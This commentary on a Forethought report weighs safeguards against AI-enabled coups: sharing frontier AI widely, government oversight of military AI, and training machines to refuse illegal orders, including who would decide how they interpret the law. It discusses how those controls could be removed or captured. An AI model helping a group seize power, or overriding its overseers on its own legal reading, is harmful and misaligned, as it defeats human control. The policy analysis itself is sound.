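Forethought wants developers to share their most powerful AI systems with auditors, large numbers of employees, and legislators from all the major parties, so that no small group has the best AI to itself. Some of those systems could help people build weapons, and wider access increases that risk. For military capabilities, it therefore suggests oversight by several government bodies instead of wide sharing.

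The most obvious objection to these safeguards is that a powerful leader could remove them on his way to power. Forethought concedes this but replies that a government can't unilaterally rewrite its contracts with AI companies, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This reply is persuasive for leaders who drift towards a self-coup, but much less so for determined ones. For example, according to a Seoul court, Yoon ordered drone flights to create a pretext for martial law two months before he declared it.

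Critics can also object that the argument rests on AI that doesn't exist yet and on armies being careless enough to trust it. Armies are often slow to adopt new equipment, and they understand the risk of mutiny. Forethought answers that competition with rival powers will push them to hurry, especially in a war, and that good rules are hard to design and may not be ready in time unless work starts now. Preparing early seems a small burden by comparison, although strict rules that slow down useful work would give people a reason to abandon them.

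The most ambitious remedy is to train machines to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. Such a machine might be better than an officer in some ways, since nobody can blackmail it over a relative or promise it a promotion. But armies may be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse orders. The law is also least clear in the crisis where it matters most, when a president and a parliament each claim to be acting legally.

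Someone would have to decide how the machines interpret the law. If whoever wrote their instructions decides, the machines may follow intentions that nobody else could find in the text. If the machines interpret the law themselves, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that they accept. Forethought considers a committee whose judgements the machines would learn to predict and follow, but warns that such a committee could stage a coup itself. Courts can't do that today, because an army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature.
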